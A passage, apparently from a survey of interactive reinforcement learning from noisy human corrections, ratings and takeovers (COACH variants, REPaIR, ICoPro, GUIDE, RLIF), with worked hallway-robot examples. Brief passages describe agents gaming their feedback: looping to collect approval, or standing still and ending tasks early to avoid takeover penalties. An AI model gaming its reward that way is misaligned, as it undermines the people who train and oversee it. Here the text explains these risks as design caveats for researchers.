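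2. Sort the signals by loss, so that those that fit the prediction best come first.
3. Keep the best-fitting share. If 30% of signals are wrong on average, keep 70% of the batch.
4. Take some of the worst-fitting signals and flip them, since the opposite of a wrong "good" must be "bad".
5. Train both the agent and the classifier on the kept and flipped signals.

If the classifier gives "good" a probability of 90% for some action, a "good" signal has a loss of about 0.1 and a "bad" signal has a loss of about 2.3. The method is therefore likely to discard or flip the "bad" signal.

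Li, Das and Taylor tested CANDERE-COACH on Cart Pole, on a grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door, and on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. With 30% of signals wrong, the method learned all three tasks and did better than Deep COACH. With 40% wrong, it still did better, but its performance was unstable in Cart Pole and fell short of the score for a successful landing in Lunar Lander. In one Cart Pole test with 30% errors, about 95% of the signals that passed the filter were correct. Flipping signals also helped, and the method couldn't learn Lunar Lander without it.

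All these errors were random. The trainer was a program that compared the agent's action with an expert policy, and the researchers flipped each of its signals independently with the same probability. They gave the method the error rate and assumed that each state-action pair has one correct label, which rules out feedback that depends on the agent's usual behaviour. When the initial examples also contained errors, the method still worked with 10% or 20% of them wrong but began to have trouble at 30%.

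If trainers share a blind spot, the filter may reverse correct signals. For example, if the initial examples come from trainers who overlook the kitchen, the classifier learns that R is good. When someone who knows about the kitchen then marks R as bad, that signal conflicts with the classifier's prediction, and the method may flip it to "good".

Two of the three researchers later examined errors that follow a pattern. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Li, Kethireddy and Das trained simulated walking and running robots on comparisons between clips. They added errors to particular kinds of comparison, such as those where the clips looked alike or where the learner's predictions were uncertain. They then tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong comparisons, which was designed for random errors.

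Some of these patterns were much more harmful than random errors. With 40% of comparisons wrong, a simulated cheetah scored 309 when the errors were random, but almost 0 when they fell on similar-looking pairs that the learner was unsure about. Methods with no filter often did better than RIME. Other patterns were easier to handle than random errors. With 30% of comparisons wrong, a walking robot scored 625 when the errors depended on how much force the robot used, and 363 when they were random.

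Errors do little harm when the options are almost equally good. In Cart Pole, an AI model that compared images was wrong 46% of the time, yet the agent learned to balance the rod. The agent failed when the researchers replaced these errors with random ones at the same rate. The model had mostly confused nearly identical images, so its wrong choices hardly mattered. But in the hallway, missing the kitchen is a serious mistake.

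### Checking the trainer against a reward

Flipping wrong labels is a good remedy for a trainer's blind spot if the agent can tell where the blind spot is. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz use the task's reward to find it. For each action, their method, REPaIR, records the highest total reward from any attempt that included the action. It scales this total from 0, for the lowest recorded total, to 1, for the highest. The scaled value is the trust placed in a "good" label for that action, and 1 minus that value is the trust placed in a "bad" label. REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, flips feedback with very low trust and ignores the rest.

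Once the robot has visited both sides of the hallway, its best totals are 10 grams for L and 2 for R. If these are the only totals so far, "good" for R has a trust of 0, and REPaIR changes it to "bad". This would happen even if nine trainers made the same mistake, because the calculation doesn't use agreement between trainers. The method does require that the robot has found the kitchen at least once and that the reward is correct.

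The errors in the simulations were systematic. The agent had to sort objects into two bins, and the researchers chose certain states in which the feedback was always wrong. They varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points and compared REPaIR with Advise at ten values of C. At every level, adding REPaIR matched or beat Advise for most values of C. Adding it to two versions of TAMER that also use a reward matched or beat those versions at every level except 100%.

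In the experiment with a real robot arm, the feedback came from a camera that lost sight of a cup whenever the gripper blocked its view. REPaIR had the highest average score, but each method had only five runs and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.44). No person gave feedback in either experiment.

A designer who had a correct reward might not need a trainer. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore combine two flawed sources in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, which appeared at the 2025 ICLR conference. One source is a *proxy reward*, a rough version of what the designer wants, such as a penalty for crashing a car. The other is a person who watches short clips of the agent and can replace one of its actions with a better one. Their method, ICoPro, repeats three phases:

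1. The agent acts, and the person corrects some of its actions.
2. The agent adjusts its action values until the corrected actions usually come out on top.
3. The agent continues to learn from the proxy reward while still trying to respect the corrections.

In the second phase, the trainer's chosen action is a label for the state, and the loss measures how far its value is from exceeding the value of every other action by a set margin. Suppose the agent values L at 2 and R at 5, the margin is 1, and the trainer corrects R to L. The loss is (5 + 1) − 2 = 4, and it reaches 0 once L is worth at least 1 more than R. In the third phase, ordinary reinforcement learning spreads the new values to earlier states. The agent also uses its own recent choices as labels in states that nobody has corrected, which keeps its policy stable and reduces the number of corrections it needs.

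Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on a simulated highway and on Atari video games. The simulated trainers, which were trained game-playing agents, corrected at most 1% of the agent's actions. The table shows average scores in three games with the larger number of corrections.

| Game | Trainer's own score | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
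| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |

The "corrections only" column shows results for a method that keeps collecting corrections as the agent learns. Copying all the corrections once, at the end, did about as well as ICoPro in one game, Alien, but usually did much worse.

To test random errors, the researchers replaced 25% or 50% of the corrections with random actions in the highway task, Boxing and Seaquest. ICoPro still performed well at 25%, and at 50% it could significantly outperform the trainers. To test systematic errors, they used weaker game-playing agents as trainers, which chose the wrong moments to step in as well as the wrong actions. ICoPro overcame these errors in most of the Atari games they tried.

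Corrections from weak simulated trainers are better evidence about systematic error than flipped labels, because a weak player makes the same mistakes repeatedly. They still don't isolate a failure of foresight, because the trainers chose their corrections using estimates of long-term value, learned from the same kind of reward that served as the proxy in the Atari games.

A small study with real people used 500 corrections in each of two tasks. In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.83, while an agent that only copied the corrections scored −11.26. In the highway driving task, where the proxy reward only penalised crashes, ICoPro crashed in 22% of drives and the copying agent in 41%. The researchers didn't measure which human corrections were wrong or why, so it's unclear from this study how much of the improvement came from overcoming mistakes and how much from making better use of a few good corrections.

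Jiang and colleagues expect the two sources to help each other because the sources are probably wrong in different situations. They leave the question of when this is true to future work. In the hallway, a reward for dust would eventually correct the mistake of a trainer who overlooks the kitchen. But if the designer had also overlooked the kitchen and given no reward for cleaning it, both sources would favour R.

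## Corrective COACH: "more" or "less" as a label for a continuous action

Jiang and colleagues' trainers corrected an agent by picking a better action from a list. When the action is a number, such as a motor voltage or a steering angle, many people can see that the robot should have turned more sharply, but few could name the right value. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans) in 2015 to learn from comments such as "turn more sharply". MacGlashan and colleagues' actor-critic method is also called COACH but is otherwise unrelated.

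### From a direction to a label

The trainer watches the agent and presses a key for "more" or "less" right after an action. The signal h is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 if the trainer stays silent. If the action has several dimensions, such as steering and speed, each dimension has its own signal. Before training starts, the designer also chooses a number e, the assumed size of the error. COACH then uses

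a + h × e

as the label for the state, where a is the action the agent took.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner can drive at any speed from 0 to 1, and e is 0.5. If it drives at 0.2 and the trainer presses "more", the label is 0.7. The trainer gave only the direction of the correction, and its size, e, is the designer's guess. In COACH's balancing experiments, e started at half the action's range and was then tuned for each task.

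The policy computes the action as a weighted sum of features, in the same way that TAMER's simplest model predicts approval. Each correction changes every weight θ by

Δθ = α × h × e × f

where f is the value of the feature and α is the step size. This is the usual supervised update for reducing the squared difference between a prediction and its label, with h × e as the difference. COACH makes no update when the trainer is silent. On fast tasks, it borrows TAMER's credit assignment and replaces f with a weighted sum of features from recent steps.

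Unlike TAMER, COACH never estimates how good an action is. It therefore doesn't have to search a continuous range for the action with the highest predicted approval, but it also has no way to compare two actions if the trainer's advice turns out to be bad.

### How earlier advice sets the step

A fixed step can overshoot when the action is already close to the target. If the robot drives at 0.3 and should drive at 0.4, "more" produces a label of 0.8. The direction is right, but the label is four times as far from the target as the original action was.

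COACH deals with this by learning a second model, H, which predicts the trainer's signal in each state. It is another weighted sum of the same features. After each correction, its weights ψ change by

Δψ = β × (h − H) × f

where β is a learning rate, and COACH then uses the absolute value |H| as the step size α for the policy. If the trainer keeps pressing the same key, the action is probably far from the target, and H moves towards 1 or −1. If the trainer alternates between the keys, the action is probably close, and H stays nearer to 0.

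The following example has a single feature that always equals 1, with e = 0.5 and β = 0.3. H and the speed both start at 0.

| Signal | H afterwards | Change in speed | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | 0.30 | +0.150 | 0.150 |
| More | 0.51 | +0.255 | 0.405 |
| More | 0.66 | +0.329 | 0.734 |
| Less | 0.16 | −0.080 | 0.654 |

The third "more" raises the speed by over twice as much as the first. A "less" then lowers H to 0.16, so the robot slows only slightly instead of undoing the last step.

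In *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019) write that |H| tends to zero when corrections alternate. They add 0.05 to the step size so that the trainer can always change the policy. But with one feature and β = 0.3, |H| would settle at about 0.18 if the signals alternated forever, because each new signal moves H three tenths of the way towards itself. A smaller β allows finer adjustment but slows the response to a large error.

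H also slows the start of training. In this example, the first correction in a new state gets only 30% of a full step, although the action is probably at its worst then. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, suspect this is why COACH was slow to start learning in one of their tests.

### Slips slow the agent down, but blind spots don't

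If every step has the same size e and the trainer presses the wrong key with probability p, the average movement in the right direction is

(1 − p) × e − p × e = (1 − 2p) × e

If 20% of corrections are wrong, the action moves 60% of a full step per correction on average. If 40% are wrong, it moves 20% of a full step, so the trainer needs about five times as many corrections to cover the same distance as with no errors. If 50% are wrong, the action makes no progress on average.

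The model H reduces the effect of an isolated slip. If H has reached 1 after many signals of "more", one accidental "less" lowers it to 0.4, so the action moves back by only 0.4 × e. But COACH can't distinguish frequent slips from fine-tuning, so it takes smaller steps even when the action is far from the target. The average of the signals is 1 − 2p, and if β is small enough for H to stay close to that average, the expected movement falls to (1 − 2p)² × e. With 40% errors, that is one twenty-fifth of a full step.

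A trainer's blind spot has the opposite effect. Suppose the vacuum cleaner in the hallway steers by an angle, from −1 for fully right to +1 for fully left, and the trainer never thinks of the dust in the kitchen on the left. The trainer presses "less" whenever the robot isn't turning fully right. The step size reflects only whether the trainer's signals agree. Here they all do, so H approaches −1 and COACH takes nearly full steps towards the wrong exit.

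### What the trainer has to know

A trainer who gives a direction needs less knowledge than one who has to name the right action. *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024) says that the trainer must know how changing the action affects performance, but not exactly how to act.

Performance still includes what happens later. One of the tasks that people taught with COACH was swinging up a pendulum, a weight on a motor too weak to lift it directly. People pressed arrow keys for the direction in which the pendulum should move, and a program converted this into more or less voltage, so they didn't need to understand the motor. They still needed to know when to swing the other way because, as with the mountain car, the correct action sometimes moves the weight away from its goal to gain momentum. A trainer who only compared the weight's height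 before and after each action would sometimes press the wrong key.

Other tasks need hardly any foresight. Celemin and colleagues had five people correct a robot arm as it drew letters, using two keys for left and right and two for up and down. The trainers could see the reference letter next to the robot's line, so they could immediately see which way to correct it. The robot had first learned each letter from five demonstrations, and the researchers then compared five rounds of corrections with five more demonstrations.

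| Arm | Error removed by one round of corrections | By five rounds of corrections | By five more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 73% | 80% | about 40% |
| Real | 54% | 84% | 31% |

Extra demonstrations made the simulated arm's letter "p" slightly worse. The corrections could also turn one symbol into another, such as a "z" into a "2" or a "V" into a "U". The first round removed about 90% of the initial error. These results show that people can shape a precise movement with very coarse signals. They provide little evidence about foresight, because each correction concerned a part of the line that the trainer could already see.

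### Balancing a pole with wrong advice

The COACH experiments tested flipped corrections on the cart-pole task from the previous section, with the added requirement that the cart stay near the centre. An attempt lasted up to 5,000 steps and ended early if the pole fell or the cart reached the edge.

The simulated trainer was a policy that could already do the task. It advised "more" when its own force was greater than the agent's and "less" when it was smaller. It commented on random steps, and its chance of commenting fell by 5% after every attempt, to about 8% of the initial rate after 50 attempts. The researchers reversed each comment with a probability of 0, 20 or 40% and ran every method 50 times.

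They compared COACH with *policy search*, a kind of reinforcement learning that varies the policy's weights at random, scores each complete attempt, and then averages the weights, counting the attempts with better scores more heavily. They also tested two combinations:

- The sequential version learned from the trainer for 50 attempts and then continued with policy search alone.
- The simultaneous version let the trainer correct the agent during each attempt and treated the corrected policies as the variations to be scored. After every ten attempts, it averaged them in the same way as policy search.

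COACH alone improved fastest during the first attempts, but it finished worse than both combinations, and wrong advice reduced its performance the most. The simultaneous version started more slowly and overtook COACH after about 30 attempts with perfect advice, 40 with 20% errors and 90 with 40% errors. It had the best final performance, and with up to 20% errors it outperformed the policy that served as its trainer. With 40% errors, the sequential version improved sharply once the trainer stopped. From then on it learned much as policy search alone did, but about 300 attempts ahead.

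In the simultaneous version, the score limits the damage from bad advice. If a series of wrong corrections makes the robot drop the pole, that attempt gets little weight in the average, and the policy moves back towards its earlier state. This requires a score that reflects what the designer wants, while COACH alone needs no score.

The formula for random flips explains why a 40% error rate slows COACH down, but it doesn't by itself explain a worse final result, since a trainer who kept giving corrections could eventually undo every error. But the simulated trainer gave corrections less and less often, and each wrong one could damage a policy that already worked. The experiment didn't test foresight, because the trainer knew how to balance the pole and every mistake was an independent flip.

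### Teaching tasks that the trainer can't perform

Five people then replaced the simulated trainer. On the cart-pole task, the agents that received human advice learned about five times faster than policy search alone. The five people also gave advice on a real pendulum task, where policy search took seven times as many attempts to reach the level COACH reached after 20. Both combinations again ended up performing better than COACH or policy search alone.

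The participants also tried the balancing tasks themselves by remote control. They practised for several attempts, and the researchers compared their best result with that of the agents the participants had taught. Lower scores are better, and the lowest possible score is about −5,000 for the cart-pole and −500 for the pendulum. For the wedge, a tilting platform, the score is the average angle from level.

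| Task | Operating by remote control | Teaching with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cart-pole | −249 | −4,576 |
| Simulated pendulum | −82 | −361 |
| Real pendulum | −68 | −391 |
| Simulated wedge | 0.228 | 0.070 |
| Real wedge | 0.272 | 0.084 |

People taught agents to balance the devices, although they never managed to balance the pendulum themselves and kept the others balanced for only a few seconds. Remote control requires the right action within a fraction of a second every time, whereas a trainer can react late, correct only some of the errors and rely on the agent to retain what it has already learned.

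*Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space* (Jauhri, Celemin and Kober, 2021) reports a similar result with a different kind of correction. Trainers said how the agent's state, such as its position, should change, instead of how its action should change. Non-experts again trained agents that did the task better than the trainers could themselves.

These findings support the idea that people can judge a direction even when they can't produce the right action. But in a balancing task the consequences follow almost immediately, so a trainer who sees a pole tip to the left doesn't have to look far ahead. The results are less likely to hold in a task where consequences take minutes to appear.

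Some errors came from the limits of what trainers could see. In another test, people taught a small robot arm to reach given points in space. They judged the distance by eye, and the developers note that people perceive depth inaccurately. Combining the corrections with policy search, which used the measured distance, reduced the average error to 7 millimetres, 40% lower than with COACH alone. A person who misjudges depth from one viewpoint will probably keep making the same mistake, so more corrections from that viewpoint might not have helped.

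Other errors arose when a program translated the trainers' corrections into joint movements. Celemin and colleagues had five people help simulated arms pass through a given point at a given time by correcting the position of the hand. The arm with 50 joints, which could move its hand in many ways, learned fastest. With corrections, it removed 95% of the initial error in about 25 attempts, whereas policy search alone had removed 87% after 500.

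Because the arm had only two joints, the program sometimes found a completely different arm position or no suitable one, so a correct "more" could become a harmful label. Advice still helped the arm remove 95% of the error in about 50 attempts instead of 210, but after 280 attempts, policy search without a trainer did better.

### Why a stored correction goes out of date

The original COACH uses each correction once and keeps only its effect on the weights. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies Based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to neural networks, which usually need many more updates. The extended method is called Deep COACH, or D-COACH, a name it shares with Arumugam and colleagues' version of the actor-critic method.

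D-COACH stores each corrected state with its label, a + h × e, in a *replay buffer*, a memory of recent examples. It trains on the new label immediately, then on a random selection from the buffer, and trains from the buffer again every ten steps. The buffer replaces the model H. In simulations of the cart-pole and a racing car seen from above, agents with a buffer and 20% wrong corrections learned better than agents with perfect corrections and no buffer.

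Ten people also taught both tasks after about five minutes of practice. An experienced trainer reached an average score of 903 on the racing task in about 75 minutes, above the 900 that counts as solving it. One key could correct several parts of an action. For example, "forward" increased the acceleration and released the brake.

The buffer creates a new problem because each label depends on the agent's action when the trainer pressed the key. Suppose e is 0.1 and the robot should drive at 0.6. The trainer presses "more" when it drives at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives labels of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A learner that minimises the squared error over all four labels outputs their average, 0.45, which is slower than the 0.5 at which the trainer last asked for more.

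Each time D-COACH replays the label 0.3 to a robot that already drives at 0.5, a signal that meant "faster" slows the robot down. This happens even though the trainer has been consistent and every correction was right when it was given, because D-COACH stores a request to change speed as a target speed.

In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) describe this as a critical limitation of COACH-based methods. They cite a master's thesis on D-COACH, López Bosque's *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* (2021), for the problem of old feedback causing wrong updates. Designers often respond by keeping only recent corrections. D-COACH kept the latest 200 in the cart-pole task and the latest 1,000 in the racing task. Li and colleagues instead treat each correction as indicating a region of acceptable actions, so an old "more" can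 remain valid after the robot has sped up.

The buffer still helped in the simulations. Without it, the network trained on each correction only once, so the gain from repeated training probably outweighed the harm from old labels. The trainer could also correct the robot again whenever an old label slowed it down, though this would take more work.

### Labels that name the right action

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, avoids outdated labels by requiring more information from the expert. A program that learns only from demonstrations may make a small mistake, reach a state that the expert never visited and have no example to follow. With DAgger, the learner acts, an expert names the right action for each state it reaches, and the learner trains on all the examples collected so far.

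*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin et al., 2019) points out that COACH, like DAgger, collects its labels in states that the learner reaches. But DAgger's labels are optimal actions, while COACH's are improvements on whatever the agent just did. In the speed example, a DAgger expert would give the label 0.6 whether the robot drove at 0.2 or 0.5, so the stored labels would also average 0.6.

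DAgger can keep its labels in memory indefinitely if the expert gets them right. But the expert has to know the exact speed and foresee the consequences of both that speed and the alternatives. With COACH, the trainer only has to say whether the speed should be more or less than it is now. This may be the only kind of label people can give for a balancing task they can't perform themselves.

Researchers still use relative corrections to reduce experts' work. *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (2025) describes a robot that learns from 20 demonstrations and then from two rounds of ten attempts each, in which an expert adjusts its movements by remote control. The paper reports that the share of time the expert spent correcting fell with each round.

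### Larger steps where the agent is unsure

Wout and colleagues address both the slow start and the outdated labels with *Gaussian processes*, models that give an uncertainty along with each prediction. The uncertainty is high in states unlike any the trainer has corrected and falls as similar examples accumulate. Their method, GPC, sets the size of each correction to

uncertainty about the policy + uncertainty about the trainer's signal + a small constant

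The first correction in an unfamiliar state therefore produces a large step, and later corrections near the same action produce smaller ones.

GPC also predicts the trainer's signal from both the state and the action, whereas the original H uses only the state, because the right correction depends on the action. If a trainer says "more" at a speed of 0.2 and "less" at 0.9, the signals appear contradictory when the model's only input is that the robot was in the hallway, but they are consistent when the input also includes the speed.

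When the trainer gives a new correction in a familiar state, GPC replaces the most similar stored label instead of adding another. In the speed example, the label 0.6 would replace 0.5, which had already replaced 0.4, so the policy wouldn't settle on the average of all four. But if the new correction is a mistake, GPC replaces a good label with a bad one, which stays until the trainer corrects it.

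Wout and colleagues compared GPC with COACH on three simulated tasks, with 0, 10 and 20% wrong advice. On a pendulum, GPC learned faster but reached a similar final level. On the cart-pole and Lunar Lander, it outperformed COACH at every error rate. The lander result is weak evidence for the adaptive step size, because COACH failed there even with perfect advice, which Wout and colleagues attribute to its hand-chosen features. A separate cart-pole test that changed only the step size gives better evidence that adapting it speeds up learning.

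With four human trainers, the two methods didn't differ significantly on the pendulum or the cart-pole, and COACH didn't show the weakness it had shown when a simulated trainer gave wrong advice. Wout and colleagues explain that people watch the effect of a correction and repeat it if it was too small, while their simulated trainer never changed its strategy. Flipping a simulated trainer's advice may therefore exaggerate the harm from occasional mistakes, because the simulation doesn't make up for them as people do.

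Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, combine corrections with a task reward in a method called PPMP (Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies). PPMP changes the action before the agent carries it out, so that the agent can find out whether the change pays off. The policy network suggests ten actions for each state, and the spread between them measures its uncertainty. For an action with one dimension, PPMP computes

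G = policy variance / (policy variance + feedback variance)

and moves the action in the trainer's direction by 0.25 + 0.5 × G of its range. G is close to 1 when the ten suggestions differ widely and close to 0 when they nearly agree. The step therefore lies between 25% and 75% of the range, and even a confident agent visibly responds to its trainer.

Scholten and colleagues set the feedback variance to 10⁻⁸, so G drops to one half only when the standard deviation of the suggestions has fallen to 0.0001. Corrections probably stayed close to their maximum size for much of the training. The method can tolerate such coarse steps because learning from the reward refines the actions. A second network learns to predict corrected actions, and a critic trained on the reward chooses between that network's prediction and the policy's suggestion.

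Randomly flipping corrections hardly affected PPMP on a pendulum, the mountain car and Lunar Lander, while D-COACH failed when more than 10% of the corrections were wrong. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which D-COACH with a buffer learned well when 20% of the corrections were wrong. The tasks and simulated trainers were different, so D-COACH's tolerance for errors probably depends heavily on the task. D-COACH also failed with three human trainers, whose feedback Scholten and colleagues describe as inconsistent.

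Scholten and colleagues also tested a simulated trainer for Lunar Lander that knew how to fly the spacecraft but not how to land it. Its advice helped the agent stay in the air and approach the landing site. The agent then learned to land from the reward, and ended up better than its trainer. An agent that learned only from this trainer's corrections would have had no signal for learning to land.

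## Learning a reward for continuous actions from approval, takeovers and pushes

Pressing "more" or "less" shows the agent which way to change its action, but if the trainer only grades the action, the agent has to find a better one itself. TAMER predicts the approval for every available action and chooses the one with the highest prediction, which is easy when the agent is choosing between two exits from a hallway. But a robot arm with seven joints can move each joint at any speed within a range. Even with only ten speeds per joint, the agent would have to compare ten million combinations before every movement, or 10²⁴ for a robot hand with 24 joints.

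Degris, Pilarski and Sutton (2012) noted that only a few reinforcement learning algorithms were practical for continuous actions in real time. The most effective ones stored a policy that outputs an action directly, and often a separate function that estimates values.

### A critic that predicts approval

This is the actor-critic design. A designer can adapt it to a human trainer by using the human reward model as the critic. The actor then shifts towards actions with higher predicted approval.

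*Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (Vien, Ertel and Chung, 2013) extended TAMER to continuous actions in this way. People used the resulting method, ACTAMER, to train agents on the mountain car and pole-balancing tasks. Vien and colleagues also combined it with learning from the task's reward, either after the human training or at the same time.

A more recent version, continuous Deep TAMER, uses neural networks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, built it because the original Deep TAMER could only choose from a list of actions. The critic F and the actor A have separate goals:

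- The critic makes the difference between its prediction F(s, a) and the trainer's signal f as small as possible.
- The actor makes F(s, A(s)), the predicted approval of its own action, as large as possible.

For example, the critic of a robot vacuum cleaner might have learned that the approval for driving at speed a is 1 − 4(a − 0.6)², which peaks at 0.6. At a speed of 0.2, this curve has a slope of 3.2, so driving slightly faster would earn more approval. With a step size of 0.05, the actor raises the speed by 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16, to 0.36. The next two steps raise the speed to about 0.46 and then 0.51.

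The slope gives the actor a direction in which to change its action, as "more" does for an agent trained with corrective COACH, but the critic has to learn the slope from grades. If the robot always drives at 0.2, the critic can't learn from the grades whether 0.3 would be better, so the actor needs to vary its actions. The actor also moves towards any action that the critic overrates. If the trainer is still watching when the robot tries that action, a new grade can correct the critic.

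CREW's *Algorithm Example*, a page about the software used for GUIDE, combines the two goals in a single loss, |F − f| − F. If this loss trained both networks, it would never correct an overrated action, because whenever F is above f the loss equals −f and so does not depend on F. The first term therefore has to train only the critic, and the second only the actor.

Continuous Deep TAMER still has a discount factor of 0, so the trainer has to foresee the consequences.

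### GUIDE: ratings as a reward

GUIDE also has an actor and a critic, but it treats the trainer's rating as a reward. The agent adds each rating to the task's own reward, and the critic estimates the discounted sum of both with γ = 0.99.

Trainers give ratings by moving the mouse pointer over a window, without clicking. The pointer's position provides a number at every step, which lets trainers express small differences and simplifies credit assignment. Zhang and colleagues assumed a constant delay in the ratings and moved each one back by two seconds in one game and one second in two others. They chose these delays by testing the interface on themselves.

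While the person rates the agent, another neural network learns to predict the ratings from the state and the action. After ten minutes, this network replaces the person and the agent trains for ten more minutes. This relies on the consistency assumption, because if people's ratings of similar behaviour vary as much as they did in *Pref-GUIDE*, the network can only learn their average.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the games and told them only to assess the agent's performance. One game was bowling. In the other two, the agent had up to 15 seconds to find a treasure or catch a fleeing opponent in a maze it could only partly see. It earned 10 points for succeeding and lost 1 point for every step.

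In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the mazes, agents trained with GUIDE had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned from the task's reward alone, and reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 points higher than that of continuous Deep TAMER. The 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, which included mentally rotating shapes, trained better agents than the group as a whole.

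The first comparison shows that untrained people can speed up learning when the agent also receives a reward. After two minutes of ratings, the agents were already exploring the treasure maze faster than agents without a trainer.

The comparison with continuous Deep TAMER is harder to interpret. GUIDE's agents received the task's reward as well as the ratings, their trainers used the pointer instead of separate "good" and "bad" signals, and the agents added up future ratings. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it doesn't show that people's ratings are rewards rather than judgements of long-run value. An agent that adds up approval can also learn to repeat a loop of actions that earns it, but the time limit and the penalty for each step restrict what the agent can gain this way.

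### RLIF: a takeover as a penalty

People who supervise a robot often do nothing until it makes a mistake, then take the controls. HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, trains the robot to copy what the person does after taking over. The robot therefore learns to act only as well as the person does. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, although it would do better to learn not to get so close.

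Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore learn from the decision to take over. RLIF stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, and it repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts, and the person takes over whenever they see fit.
2. The robot's last action before each takeover gets a reward of −1, and steps without a new takeover get 0.
3. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm trains on all the stored data and learns to maximise the discounted reward.

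The best possible total is 0, which the robot gets if nobody ever has to take over. The critic passes each penalty back to the moves that came before it, slightly reduced at each step. If a robot makes ten moves a second and the person reacts half a second late, the penalty falls five moves after the mistake. With γ = 0.99, the critic learns a value of about −0.99⁵ ≈ −0.95 for the mistaken move, so the method doesn't need a separate correction for reaction time.

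A robot can avoid takeovers without doing its job. If the person lets it stand still, it earns the best possible total reward by doing so. With only negative rewards, it may also benefit from ending the task early, like the agents that Knox and Stone expected to drive into a pit to escape punishment. The person therefore also has to take over when the robot stands still or tries to end the task early.

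#### When people take over

RLIF assumes that people are more likely to take over when the robot acts badly. Luo and colleagues' simulated person has a policy for acting and a separate value function, Q_ref, for judging. The person takes over with probability β if

Q_ref(s, person's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. A person with a small δ objects to small mistakes. The separate value function allows for people who recognise good driving but can't drive well themselves.

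In the three-exit version of the hallway, turning left (L) is worth 9 grams of dust, going straight on (S) 5 and turning right (R) 2. In this example, a person judges these values correctly but would go straight on, with δ = 1 and β = 0.95.

| Robot's action | Person's action better by | Chance of a takeover | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −4 | 5% | −0.05 |
| S | 0 | 5% | −0.05 |
| R | 3 | 95% | −0.95 |

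A robot that copied the person would go straight on. With RLIF, it learns to avoid turning right, but the signal doesn't favor either of the other exits, so the robot can do better than the person but won't reliably find the best exit.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The *reference policy* is the one whose values the person uses as a standard. The shortfall is at most

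(the reference policy's shortfall or the person's, whichever is smaller) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the reference policy or from the person, whichever is more often. For DAgger, the limit has the same form but uses only the person's shortfall. If the reference policy falls 5 points short and the person 12, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 10. The limits are then 15 points for RLIF and 22 for DAgger.

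The proof needs stronger assumptions than the takeover rule above. The person must object whenever the robot's action is more than δ worse than the reference policy's choice, and the person's own actions must never be more than δ worse than that choice. The person who would go straight on violates the second assumption, because S is 4 grams worse than L and δ is only 1. The theorem therefore covers only people who act almost as well as they judge. Whether a robot can learn from someone much clumsier has to be tested in the experiments.

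#### Simulated experts and a real robot

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill. The table shows the results with the weakest expert in each task. For the walker and the hopper, a score of 100 matches a strong reference policy, while scores for the hand are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Copying the initial demonstrations only |
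|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF far outperformed its experts when they took over at sensible moments. HG-DAgger did worse than copying the initial demonstrations, so the weak experts' corrections hurt its performance.

These results depend on demonstrations as well as takeovers. All the methods started with 10 to 50 demonstrations from a strong policy, which RLIF stored with rewards of 0. The hopper scored 75 even with random takeovers, which gave no information about which actions were bad. The demonstrations probably account for much of that score, since their actions had never led to a penalty.

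RLIF's performance depended heavily on the quality of the expert's judgement. With the weakest walking expert, it scored 103 when the value function used for judging came from a strong policy, 67 when it came from a middling one and 34 from a poor one. RLIF requires less skill at the task itself, but people still need to recognise when the robot's prospects are getting worse.

Luo and colleagues then had a human operator supervise a real arm with seven joints, which learned from camera images. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and after about 20 minutes of training it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate. The operator was an experienced user, and in both tasks a person can see problems coming within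 the five seconds that an attempt lasts. The experiment shows that real takeovers can give a robot enough information to learn a task, but it does not show how closely people follow the assumed rule.

### A push as evidence about what matters

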